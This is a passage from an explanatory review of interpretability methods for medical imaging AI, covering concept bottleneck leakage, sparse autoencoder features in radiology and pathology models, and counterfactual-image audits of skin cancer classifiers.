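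### Leakage and missing concepts

The doctor reads q₁ = 0.9 as "probably a lung edge". But the number can also carry information that has nothing to do with lung edges. During training, the model might settle on 0.92 for X-rays with a drain and 0.88 for those without, and the layers that follow could learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. In the definition that Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses for leakage about the diagnosis, it occurs when

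I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the model's version of the concept, C is the true concept, Y is the diagnosis, and I (mutual information) measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Concept scores can carry a lot of information beyond the concepts they are named for. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The correct answer to both concepts was always "no", which gave no help with the task, yet the second network was right 69% of the time instead of 50%. It could do this because a score between 0 and 1 reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance varies between digits.

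Leakage gets worse when the list omits an important concept. Mahinpei and colleagues made artificial data in which the label depended on three independent concepts, and gave the model only two of them. A predictor using the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 because it had encoded the third concept in its scores for the other two. A clinician would see an excellent result and two sensibly named concepts, with no sign that a third was missing.

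One way to detect leakage is to train the same simple classifier twice, once on the true concepts and once on the model's scores. If the scores predict the diagnosis better than the true concepts do, they contain extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) bases its measure on this comparison. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting a leaky model's scores may reduce its accuracy. When the doctor changes 0.92 to 1, she also deletes any information about the drain that the score contained.

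Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. In a test on 200 bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A leaky model, with 500 additional unnamed numbers, identified 73.3% and recognised the concepts almost as well. The leaky model's developer had also trained it to predict correctly when a user supplies all the true concepts, and it responded well to corrections. For a given species, its five largest weights overlapped with those of the non-leaky model by 4.3 out of 5, about as much as two non-leaky models overlapped with each other (4.5).

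This is a good argument for a clinician who wants an accurate model that she can correct. It is much less reassuring for an auditor, because the model could encode the presence of a chest drain in the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. They are, but many people want a concept bottleneck to limit that problem, and sometimes it does. When Koh and colleagues tested models on images of birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, their bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong, compared with 63% for a standard model. This was probably because concepts such as wing colour appear in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds. Drains and collapsed lungs appear together much more consistently, so a pneumothorax model may benefit less.

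### GleasonXAI: concepts from pathologists

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, using Gleason patterns 3 to 5, where 5 is the most aggressive. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) presents GleasonXAI, a model that first labels tissue with the descriptions pathologists use to justify a pattern. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience, helped create the data. The final set has 1,015 images of small tissue cores, and three pathologists marked the descriptions on each image.

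For every pixel, the model predicts a probability for each of nine descriptions and for benign tissue. It then adds up the probabilities of the descriptions that belong to each pattern. If it gives 0.45 to poorly formed glands and 0.25 to cribriform glands (which have sieve-like holes), pattern 4 gets 0.70. Because this step is a fixed sum, no later layer can be trained to use hidden differences in the scores, which greatly reduces the scope for leakage. How the network gets from pixels to a description such as "cribriform" is still opaque.

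The pathologists often disagreed about the descriptions. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several people, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Within the groups of three, it ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 for the patterns and from −0.05 to 0.86 for the descriptions. It averaged 0.61 for individual glands, but was only 0.15 for single cells. At least two of the three agreed on the pattern for 97.5% of tissue pixels, and on the description for 86.4%. The pathologists had already seen a Gleason grading of each core, which may have raised their agreement on the patterns.

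Mittmann and colleagues kept the pathologists' disagreement in the training data. If two pathologists chose one description and the third chose another, the model's targets for that pixel were 2/3 and 1/3. With one standard training objective, this raised the average Dice coefficient across the patterns from 0.168 with majority votes to 0.625. The final model reached an overall Dice of 0.713 for the patterns, compared with 0.691 for conventional models trained on the patterns directly. So naming the concepts did not reduce accuracy, at least as measured against the same group of pathologists.

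The model does poorly on rare findings. It never ranked comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside a tumour, as the most likely description, although pathologists need to look for it when they assess risk. More than half of the pixels marked as comedonecrosis were also labelled "solid groups of tumour cells" by at least one pathologist. Both belong to pattern 5, so the grade can still be right when the explanation omits an important finding. Mittmann and colleagues did not test whether pathologists grade better with the model, although reader studies in dermatology have tested similar explanations. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) has since used the same annotations to name sparse features.

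### Does the model depend on the concept, or only correlate with it?

Few hospitals can recruit 54 specialists to label images. MONET (medical concept retriever), which Chanwoo Kim, Su-In Lee and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to automate this labeling for skin disease. It connects images of skin with medical terms, according to the University of Washington's Allen School in *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models from unimodal dermatology datasets* reports that its developers trained it on 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical papers and textbooks. MONET converts an image and a term into representations in the same space, and the angle between them shows how well the term fits the image. An auditor can then label thousands of images and look for concepts that are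 associated with a model's predictions or errors.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, object that this kind of audit can accuse an innocent model. Suppose a pneumothorax model ignores drains completely and flags exactly the right X-rays. An auditor tests it on 50 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 45 of which show a drain, and 50 without one, 5 of which show a drain. The model flags 90% of the X-rays with drains and 10% of the others. That looks like a serious shortcut, but erasing every drain would change nothing. (The disagreement is a friendly one, since Roxana Daneshjou is an author of both papers.)

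An alternative, visual concept ranking, combines automatic labels with TCAV's directions. A general image-and-text model scores each image against up to 20,000 common English words and a list of medical terms. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the audited model's internal numbers that best predicts those scores. The method then averages S over all the images, using its size as well as its sign, and ranks the words that pass a strict significance test. Testing 20,000 words takes about 90 seconds on one graphics card.

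To test whether the ranking detects dependence, Janizek and colleagues needed models whose dependence they knew. They trained OpenFlamingo, an open model that reads images and text, to label pictures of simple shapes as positive or negative. In the training images, one feature, such as red, always went with "positive", and a second, such as green, usually went with "negative". In the audit images they reversed the second relationship, so green usually appeared in positive images. They measured the true effect of green by comparing the model's output with and without it on a balanced set of images.

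Visual concept ranking correctly identified the direction of the second feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated concept labels with the model's outputs. Both methods were nearly always correct (98% and 100%) for the first feature, whose relationship had not changed.

The researchers obtained the 18% with a simpler stand-in for MONET that works on the same principle. They also designed the reversal to mislead a correlation. When the audit images resembled the training images, both methods worked, and the correlation was slightly more accurate. The ranking also failed for position, such as left versus right, which matters in a chest X-ray and which a heat map shows well.

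The method did find a plausible shortcut in skin images. The words "tattoo" and "purpura" ranked high for malignancy, and the images that matched them best showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The ranking suggested that ink would affect the model on darker skin in every case, but on lighter skin only when the prompt contained no example diagnoses. Janizek and colleagues then added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin, and the model's malignancy scores followed this pattern. This confirms that the model reacts to ink, but because the pictures had no lesions, the test doesn't measure how many real patients the model would misdiagnose. On chest X-rays, one of the top words for telling normal from abnormal was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

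The automatic names are only clues, as "tattoo" shows, so someone has to look at the images behind them. The method also needs the model's gradients, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't get. Such a hospital can still learn something from correlations if it chooses its test images carefully. If half of the X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, and half of those without one do too, the model that ignores drains flags 50% of the X-rays with drains and 50% of those without, and the false alarm disappears. Patients with drains may still differ in other ways, such as being more seriously ill, so changing the drain in the image and running the model again is a more direct test.

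## Can readable features be found inside a representation?

The concept methods described so far start from a list of words or labelled images, so they can test for a chest drain only if drains are on the list. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the representation itself into thousands of features, without using any labels. People, or more often language models, then propose descriptions of what each feature responds to. If one responds to drains, an auditor who never suspected drains might find it.

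### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like TCAV, the method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the representation. It also assumes that the encoder stores more concepts than the representation has numbers, which researchers call superposition. A list of 1,024 numbers has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, but many more fit if they overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm as long as each image contains only a few of the concepts.

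In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) checked part of this on MedCLIP, an encoder for chest X-rays. They pasted pairs of X-rays onto one canvas. The representation of the combined image pointed in almost the same direction as a weighted sum of the two X-rays' separate representations (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). This is only modest support, because combining two X-rays on one canvas is different from having two findings in one chest.

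The autoencoder has a small encoder of its own, which turns the representation z into a longer list of features, f. Its decoder then tries to rebuild z from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so ẑ is just f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant. The medical model stays unchanged while training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

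The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds z. The second term penalizes every active feature, so that only a few are active for any one image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) turned the 768 numbers for each chest X-ray into 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active in an average image. *SCALE* (2026), which builds counterfactual versions of whole microscope slides, uses 12,288 features.

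Rotating z does not change the features or the loss if W_enc and W_dec rotate with it, so features avoid the problem that makes single coordinates of z hard to interpret.

A feature can be sparse without matching one concept. Suppose an X-ray has z = (3, 4), where the direction (1, 0) stands for a collapsed lung and (0, 1) for a drain. The autoencoder can rebuild z exactly from these two features, with activations of 3 and 4 and a sparsity penalty of 7λ. It can also rebuild z exactly from a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, which lowers the penalty to 5λ. If nearly all X-rays with a drain look like this one, training will favour the single feature, which stands for "collapsed lung with drain" and can't separate the disease from the shortcut. Something like this may have happened in MedCLIP, where Renzulli and colleagues report a feature whose automatically generated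 name combines a severe right-sided pneumothorax, air under the skin and several lines or tubes.

The charge also makes the autoencoder understate activations. With λ = 1, the single feature above would settle at 4.5 instead of 5. Newer designs therefore drop the charge and simply keep the largest activations in each batch of training examples. Many also train nested autoencoders, named Matryoshka after the Russian dolls:

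loss = Σₘ ‖z − (W₁:ₘ f₁:ₘ + b_dec)‖²

Here m takes several values, such as 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and 1:m means the first m features. The first 512 features have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, which pushes broad concepts into the earliest features and details into later ones.

### Collect, name, test, remove

To review a feature, reviewers first run many images through the model and collect those that activate the feature most. Someone then has to identify what those images have in common. Abdulaal and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do this by reading the radiologists' reports for the ten X-rays that activated each feature most. It named features for pacemakers, deep brain stimulators, piercings and X-rays with inverted brightness, without anyone having to suspect them in advance. But each name is based on what radiologists wrote about ten X-rays, and the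 feature may respond to something else.

The name therefore needs a test on new images. A judge, usually another language model, gets the name and a mixture of examples that do and don't activate the feature, and has to say which are which. Precision (P) is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of activating examples that the judge finds. A common summary is

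F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the examples activate the feature, a judge who flips a coin gets an F1 score of about 0.5. A judge who says "yes" every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.67. A judge given a name as vague as "chest X-ray with findings" can therefore score well above a coin flip, so scores below about 0.7 are weak evidence that a name fits its feature.

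Shuffling the names among the features gives a better baseline than a coin flip. When Renzulli and colleagues did this, accuracy dropped, so the names were not accurate just by chance. They list 21 distinct names with an accuracy above 70% for the autoencoder's features and two for MedCLIP's original numbers. These counts exaggerate the difference because the autoencoder has 16 times as many units, but Renzulli and colleagues also report that a larger share of its units have accurate names.

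Even an accurate name says only what a feature responds to. To find out whether the prediction uses it, an auditor can set the feature to zero. With a linear last layer the effect follows directly from the formulas:

score = w·z + b = Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(z − ẑ) + constant

Feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score. Suppose an X-ray with a drain has a pneumothorax score of 2, its drain feature has an activation of 5, and w·d for that feature is 0.8. The feature contributes 4, so removing it lowers the score to −2 and the probability of pneumothorax from 88% to 12%. If the last part of the model is not linear, the auditor has to rerun that part with the feature set to zero.

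The term w·(z − ẑ) comes from the part of z that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It belongs to no feature, so a review of the features could in principle miss a shortcut there.

### MAIRA-2: what happens when every feature gets a name

Studies of sparse features often show a few impressive examples, but Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, tried to name nearly all the features they found. They studied MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report from the current X-ray and, if available, an earlier one with its report. The model computes a separate representation for each token, a small piece of text or image. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the representations of 34.7 million tokens, each made up of 4,096 numbers from a middle layer. The autoencoder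 had 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active per token.

The language model GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples and then applied the name to 200 other examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5.

One of the best features, with a score of 0.96, was for the placement or removal of chest tubes, which is what an auditor of the pneumothorax model would hope to find. Other high-scoring features concerned a winding or calcified aorta (0.89) and the use of the word "however" (0.93). Most of the failures had names that would fit almost any report. Seventeen features got the same name, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", and scored 0.50. Recall was consistently higher than precision, as one would expect of names that are too broad. The researchers also counted seven apparent repeats among the 61 features that scored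 above 0.85, including two features for a raised diaphragm.

These results can't show how many features are meaningless, because GPT-4o never saw the X-rays. The researchers gave it only the text because they doubted it could read the images reliably. A feature for something visible that radiologists rarely mention would probably have failed. For the same reason, the chest tube feature might respond to the words "chest tube" in a report rather than to a tube in the X-ray.

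The test was also easier than real use in that it compared examples from the top fifth of a feature's activations with examples where the feature was inactive. A clinician would often see a feature at an intermediate level, and the test did not examine what the feature means at that level.

### Steering

Removal asks whether the model needs a feature. Steering instead adds the feature and checks whether the output changes as its name predicts. At every token, Bouzid and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal numbers, h:

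h′ = h + αdᵢ

They used α = 10 to strengthen a concept and α = −10 to weaken it. A language model then compared the steered reports with the originals for 7,906 X-ray studies, and scored changes related to the concept separately from all other changes.

Steering sometimes worked. Steering a feature for "describing findings without comparison to prior images" removed the comparisons from one report and left the rest of its meaning unchanged. But no feature changed only the intended content in more than 11.3% of reports. Steering the feature for fluid around the lung changed the intended finding along with something else in 27.4% of reports. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change noticeably.

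The worst cases would be dangerous in a clinic. One feature had a good naming score (0.86) for "immediate notification of findings by telephone". Steering it added findings of a small pneumothorax and fluid around the left lung to a report that had said there was no pneumothorax, but did not add any mention of a telephone call.

A feature can be named correctly and still give a bad result in this test. Adding the fluid feature should change nothing if the report already describes fluid, and fluid and partly collapsed lung tissue often occur together. Adding the same large amount of a feature at every token also puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself. Still, these results mean that a developer can't use the features as reliable controls, for instance to stop the model from reporting findings it often gets wrong.

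### Reports assembled from features

Abdulaal and colleagues use feature names more directly. Their system, SAE-Rad, finds which features are active for an X-ray and has a language model combine their names into a report. On a measure of factual accuracy, it scored 37.2, about the same as the much larger radiology model CheXagent (36.9) but well below MAIRA-2 (50.4).

In a small reader study, one radiologist at the UK training grade ST3 checked 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing which system had written each one. The third set came from a simple baseline that copied the report of the most similar X-ray in the archive.

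| System | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Edits with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 (76%) | 3 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 (84%) | 8 |
| Copied report | 44 | 35 (80%) | 5 |

Abdulaal and colleagues emphasise that SAE-Rad had the fewest serious errors, with three against eight and five for the others. But one radiologist reviewed reports for ten patients, so the difference could easily be luck, and the radiologist had to change about three-quarters of SAE-Rad's sentences. The study tested finished reports, so it can't show whether any particular feature was named correctly.

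### What ten features keep

A short list of features is useful only if it keeps most of the information in the representation. In the Stanford study of CT and MRI, Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on 909,873 images from 1,844 scans and held back data from three of the ten institutions for testing. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 94% of the variation in BiomedParse's representations.

The reconstruction score turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. Some autoencoders reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in representations from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights, although those representations are nearly useless for recognising anatomy. DINOv3 was harder to reconstruct than BiomedParse (65% to 84%) but slightly better for prediction. A developer who reports only a high reconstruction score has therefore shown very little about the features.

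With just ten of more than a thousand features, classifiers recovered up to 87.8% of BiomedParse's original score and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages are inflated because guessing scores 0.5, which is already 55% of BiomedParse's 0.907. Counting only the part of the score above guessing, ten features still kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

Sparse features could also make similar cases easier to judge. The researchers searched for similar images using only the five most active features of each image. For BiomedParse, the results were almost as close to the original image as those from a full search (an average similarity of 0.954 against 0.976). If the five features have good names, a doctor can see why the software matched two cases, which an ordinary nearest-neighbour search doesn't show. High scores on this similarity measure are probably easy to get, though, since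 searching with a single feature already reached 0.93.

The names came from the vision-language model MedGemma, which described each model's 100 most coherent features using five images per feature and scan data such as the body part. A second copy of MedGemma then chose which of five descriptions matched the images. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance.

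This is a weaker test than the one for MAIRA-2. The judge saw the same five images that had produced the name, so a name that fitted only those five would pass. No clinician checked any of the names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. The scans also covered only normal anatomy. The study shows that features can match organs, scan types and viewing planes, but a radiologist mostly needs to know about abnormalities.

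### Features named from pathologists' outlines

The strongest evidence that a prediction depends on named features comes from a Gleason grading system that Zafeiriou and colleagues published in November 2026. The system doesn't use a language model to name features. UNI2-h, a foundation model for pathology, produces 1,536 numbers for each square of tissue about 32 micrometres wide. A sparse autoencoder then converts these numbers into 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active in each square.

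The researchers first trained the autoencoder on 4,048 biopsy slides, without labels. They then trained it further on 812 of the GleasonXAI tissue cores, using the pathologists' outlines of shapes such as cribriform glands. For each shape, a small linear layer learned to predict from the features what share of the pathologists had marked that shape in a given square of the image. Every feature reached this layer through a gate, and each open gate added to the loss, so training closed most of them. Features whose gates stayed open were named after the shape.

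This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 features: 24 for cribriform glands, 17 for poorly formed and fused glands, 16 for well-formed glands, 15 for cords of cells, 12 for solid groups and 5 for comedonecrosis. The counts add up to more than 69 because some features belong to several shapes. The autoencoder's weights kept changing during this step, so the pathologists' outlines helped create the features as well as name them.

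A separate network predicts the Gleason pattern from all 2,048 features, whereas a concept bottleneck model would use only the named ones. Because the features are the network's input, no information is lost between the explanation and the prediction, and setting features to zero directly tests what the network uses.

Deleting part of the input could disturb any network, so the researchers repeated each removal with 20 random sets of unnamed features. Each random set had as many features as the original set, and its features were active about as often.

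| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in predictions of that pattern, 506 slides | Same removal, 100 slides | Random removals, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The named features clearly matter much more than the random ones, but the comparison has a weakness. It matched the sets on how often their features were active but not on where they were active, and the named features are mostly active in tumour. A random set that responds mainly to the surrounding tissue could hardly affect the tumour grade. Random sets as active in tumour as the named features would have been a harder test.

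Removing the features for well-formed glands also raised the number of pattern 4 predictions by 52%, which makes sense because well-formed glands distinguish pattern 3 from the higher patterns. But removing all 34 pattern 4 features left about half of the pattern 4 predictions unchanged, so much of the network's evidence for that pattern must come from unnamed features.

For pattern 5, removing features doesn't show which shape was responsible, so a pathologist can't really use the system to find out whether comedonecrosis in particular raised the grade. Taking out the features for cords removed 69% of the predictions, those for solid groups 81%, and those for comedonecrosis 65%. The removed predictions overlap because solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords, and pathologists often marked the shapes in the same places.

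Using the sparse features reduced accuracy only slightly. The same type of network had an average Dice coefficient of 0.742 with UNI2-h's original numbers as input and 0.728 with the sparse features. On biopsies from another hospital, the sparse version did better for patterns 4 and 5. The map of cribriform glands also worked there without retraining, with a score of 0.849, though the test images came from only 21 patients and the uncertainty range is 0.72 to 0.98.

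### Finding and removing a shortcut

Even 69 named features are too many to read for each patient. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) reduces an explanation to four to six axes, each contrasting one group of diagnoses with another. It uses a kind of concept bottleneck rather than a sparse autoencoder. The model learns 144 concepts without labels, then groups them into the axes. One axis for skin images, for example, has moles and melanoma at one end and lesions of the surface skin cells at the other.

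Each concept's evidence goes to the axes in shares that add up to 1, so the axes account for the whole prediction:

score(A) − score(B) = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + constant

A is the predicted diagnosis, B is an alternative, and μⱼ is the evidence from axis j for A over B. If three axes contribute 1.5, −0.4 and 0.2 and the constant is zero, A leads by 1.3, mainly because of the first axis. Typically, one to three axes supply 80% of the evidence for the prediction, while the same share takes 15 to 27 of the original concepts. The sum is exact, but the axes' names come from models that match images with a fixed list of terms, and Huang and colleagues note that blinded clinicians have not yet checked those names.

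To test whether the axes expose shortcuts, the researchers added one to the training images by drawing a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions. The model's accuracy fell by 25.1 points to 58.1% on test images where they had moved the dot to other diagnoses.

The dot's influence was spread over 12 of the 144 concepts, but one end of a single axis carried 83% of its evidence for melanoma. The naming model ranked "a green dot" above every clinical term as a label for that end. Removing the axis raised accuracy to 78.0%, while removing the best of the other axes lowered it by 1.2 points on average. When the shortcut was weaker, with the dot on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, removing the axis improved accuracy by less, from 75.3% to 80.5%.

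This is a real success, but the target was easy because a green dot doesn't resemble anything in skin, and the fixed list of terms must have included it.

The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. One axis in a chest X-ray model tracked whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back, as they usually do when staff take the image at the bedside of a very sick patient. The model scored 0.88 on images where the view and the disease followed their usual association, and 0.66 where they didn't. Huang and colleagues tested four other suspicious axes across their datasets and found that the models did not rely on the suspected cues. They left fixing the chest model to future work.

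Scanner differences are a more common problem for hospitals, and removing them has proved harder. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (*EXPOSE*, 2026) used 8,141 pairs of images of the same prostate tissue from two acquisition set-ups. They trained a linear classifier to identify the set-up from 3,840 sparse features. They then zeroed the features with the largest weights for the second set-up and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

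Removing 256 features raised the average score on the two known set-ups only from 0.693 to 0.696. On four unfamiliar set-ups, removing 3,500 features gave the best score, 0.622, compared with 0.609 with all the sparse features kept and 0.614 for the original representation. For thin tissue sections, the original representation was still better than any sparse version.

It is hard to describe discarding 91% of the features as removing the scanner's influence and keeping the biology. A classifier with only 340 inputs may simply have had fewer chances to pick up irrelevant details. Witte and colleagues do show that the features most useful for recognising the set-up are mostly not those most useful for predicting relapse, and that some of the set-up features respond to the empty background of the slide. An auditor could use that as a warning even if removing the features barely helps.

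### Would another training run find the same features?

The most basic objection to sparse features is that they may depend on the random weights from which training starts. Zafeiriou and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose (2025) showing that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights can learn different features. One auditor might find a feature for chest drains while another finds none using the same model and images, so failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

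The Gleason study partly addresses this. The researchers repeated the naming step seven times, three of them on autoencoders they had trained independently. The map's accuracy varied by less than 0.01 for five of the six shapes, and ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 for comedonecrosis. So a pathologist could rely on most of the maps whichever run the developer used. But every run used pathologists' labels to pull the features towards the same shapes, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't do. The removal results also come from only one run.

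Developers can also train a model's axes to match across copies. Huang and colleagues train three copies of their model's axes together and reward agreement between them. The worst-matching axis had a correlation of only 0.19 between copies without the reward, and at least 0.85 on all five datasets with it.

A separate problem is that a feature may track something more general than the shape it is named for. In the Gleason study, on cores not used to name the features, all 16 features for well-formed glands, 20 of the 24 for cribriform glands and 14 of the 15 for cords were more strongly linked to their own shape than to any other. This was true of only 3 of the 12 features for solid groups and 1 of the 5 for comedonecrosis. A name like "pattern 5 tissue" would be more accurate for those two sets of features.

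Expert checking is rare in this research, partly because pathologists can't review thousands of features for every new model. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with a laboratory measurement, comparing groups of sparse features with maps of gene activity from the same piece of tissue for 52 cell types. In one encoder, a group of features had a correlation of 0.81 with the gene activity of ovarian cancer cells. The ranking of 11 encoders was stable over five training runs, which suggests that each run finds comparable matches, though not necessarily the same features. The method works only for things that genes can identify, so it couldn't check a feature that responds to a chest drain, for example.

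The Gleason study had more expert input than the others here. Its feature names come from pathologists' outlines, and its map of pattern 5 agreed well with each of six pathologists on 101 cores that the system had never used (scores of 0.846 to 0.919). No reader study has tested whether pathologists grade better with the maps, and the Gleason study covers only one encoder.

The autoencoder has 1,979 unnamed features, which carry more than half of the total activation in tumour tissue. When the researchers graded the same biopsies from three scanners, agreement with one pathologist was 0.80 on the first scanner and 0.66 on the worst. None of the autoencoder's 69 feature names describes this scanner effect, which probably starts before the autoencoder, because a comparison network that read UNI2-h's original numbers also did worse.

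## What do altered images reveal about the features a model relies on?

An auditor who suspects that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can test this directly by erasing the drain from an X-ray and running the model again. When nobody knows what to erase, software can create a counterfactual image by finding a minimal alteration that changes the model's prediction. A person then compares the two images and works out what is different. If the drain has faded from the altered X-ray while the lung looks the same, the model is probably using the drain as a shortcut.

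### Close to the original, with a different prediction

In the representation, the smallest change is easy to calculate. For the earlier example with z = (5, 10), w = (2, 1) and b = −18, the score is 2, and the nearest point with a score of 0 is (4.2, 9.6). This tells a radiologist nothing, so the search has to take place among images. Given an X-ray x, the software looks for an image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

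ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ·d(x, x′) + μ·r(x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered image, t is the prediction the reviewer wants to see (say 10% instead of 88%), and ℓ measures the gap between them. The term d measures how much the image has changed, and r measures how unrealistic it looks. The constants λ and μ set the weights of d and r.

Without r, the search would usually find a useless image. Suppose changing the brightness of any one of an X-ray's million pixels by one level out of 256 can move the score by 0.000002. Changing every pixel by one level, in whichever direction lowers the score, lowers it by 2. The patient's predicted probability falls from 88% to 50%, and nobody could see the difference in the image. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*,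 exclude these by requiring a counterfactual to be realistic and to preserve what the original image shows.

### A generator guided by the model

To keep the images realistic, most methods train a second network, called a generator, on real medical images. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, adapted an existing generator of this kind to audit five AI devices for skin cancer. (The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).) Their generator G receives an image x and one of ten target ranges, c, for the device's output, such as 0 to 0.1. Training adjusts G to reduce

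loss = L_real + L_pred + 3·L_cycle

L_real is high when another network, the discriminator, can distinguish G's images from real ones. L_pred is high when the device's output for the new image is far from the target range. L_cycle is high when editing an image and then editing it back doesn't restore the original, so it discourages unnecessary changes.

The original method gave L_cycle a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 to make the differences visible to people, so what counts as a "minimal" change depends partly on the developer's judgement.

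DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator, which originally compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. Suppose patients with a high pneumothorax score often have heart-monitor leads on their chests. Adding leads to generated high-score images could then make them harder for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones, even if the model under audit did not use leads in its predictions. The new discriminator compares generated images with all real images, which removes this advantage of adding leads.

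### Five skin cancer devices

The five devices were two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) and a close copy of the winner of the 2020 SIIM-ISIC competition. A later version of ModelDerm has European approval. For each device, the researchers trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

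The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original image. Reviewers compared these two versions with each other, not with the original, so a flaw the generator added to both would not look like a difference. The researchers discarded a pair unless its two versions fell on opposite sides of the device's decision threshold, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. An original stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five devices. This left 92 photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to roughly match that number.

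The two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs separately, in random order and without knowing which device or prediction an image belonged to. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then wrote down every difference they noticed. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these notes into standard terms, so "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could select these terms or add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour. At that rate, reviewing 192 images for each of five devices would take one dermatologist about 24 hours, which an outside research group can manage but a busy clinic probably can't.

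All five devices relied partly on signs that dermatologists use. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every device, and it nearly always made the prediction more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. More colours in the lesion also usually pointed to malignancy.

The devices also responded to the skin around the lesion, often differently from one another. Pinker skin shifted DeepDerm's prediction toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant. Hair usually went with benign predictions in dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant ones in photographs. In one case, Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin had no prominent network of fine lines.

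A heat map probably would not have shown most of this. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, points out in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that the attributes that matter in dermatology can overlap and appear as differences in texture and tone.

To check one of the findings without a generator, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and ran the devices again. The predictions moved in the directions expected from the counterfactuals. The largest average change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence that lighting or camera settings can affect a diagnosis. The check covered only colour because no reliable method existed for changing most of the other attributes individually.

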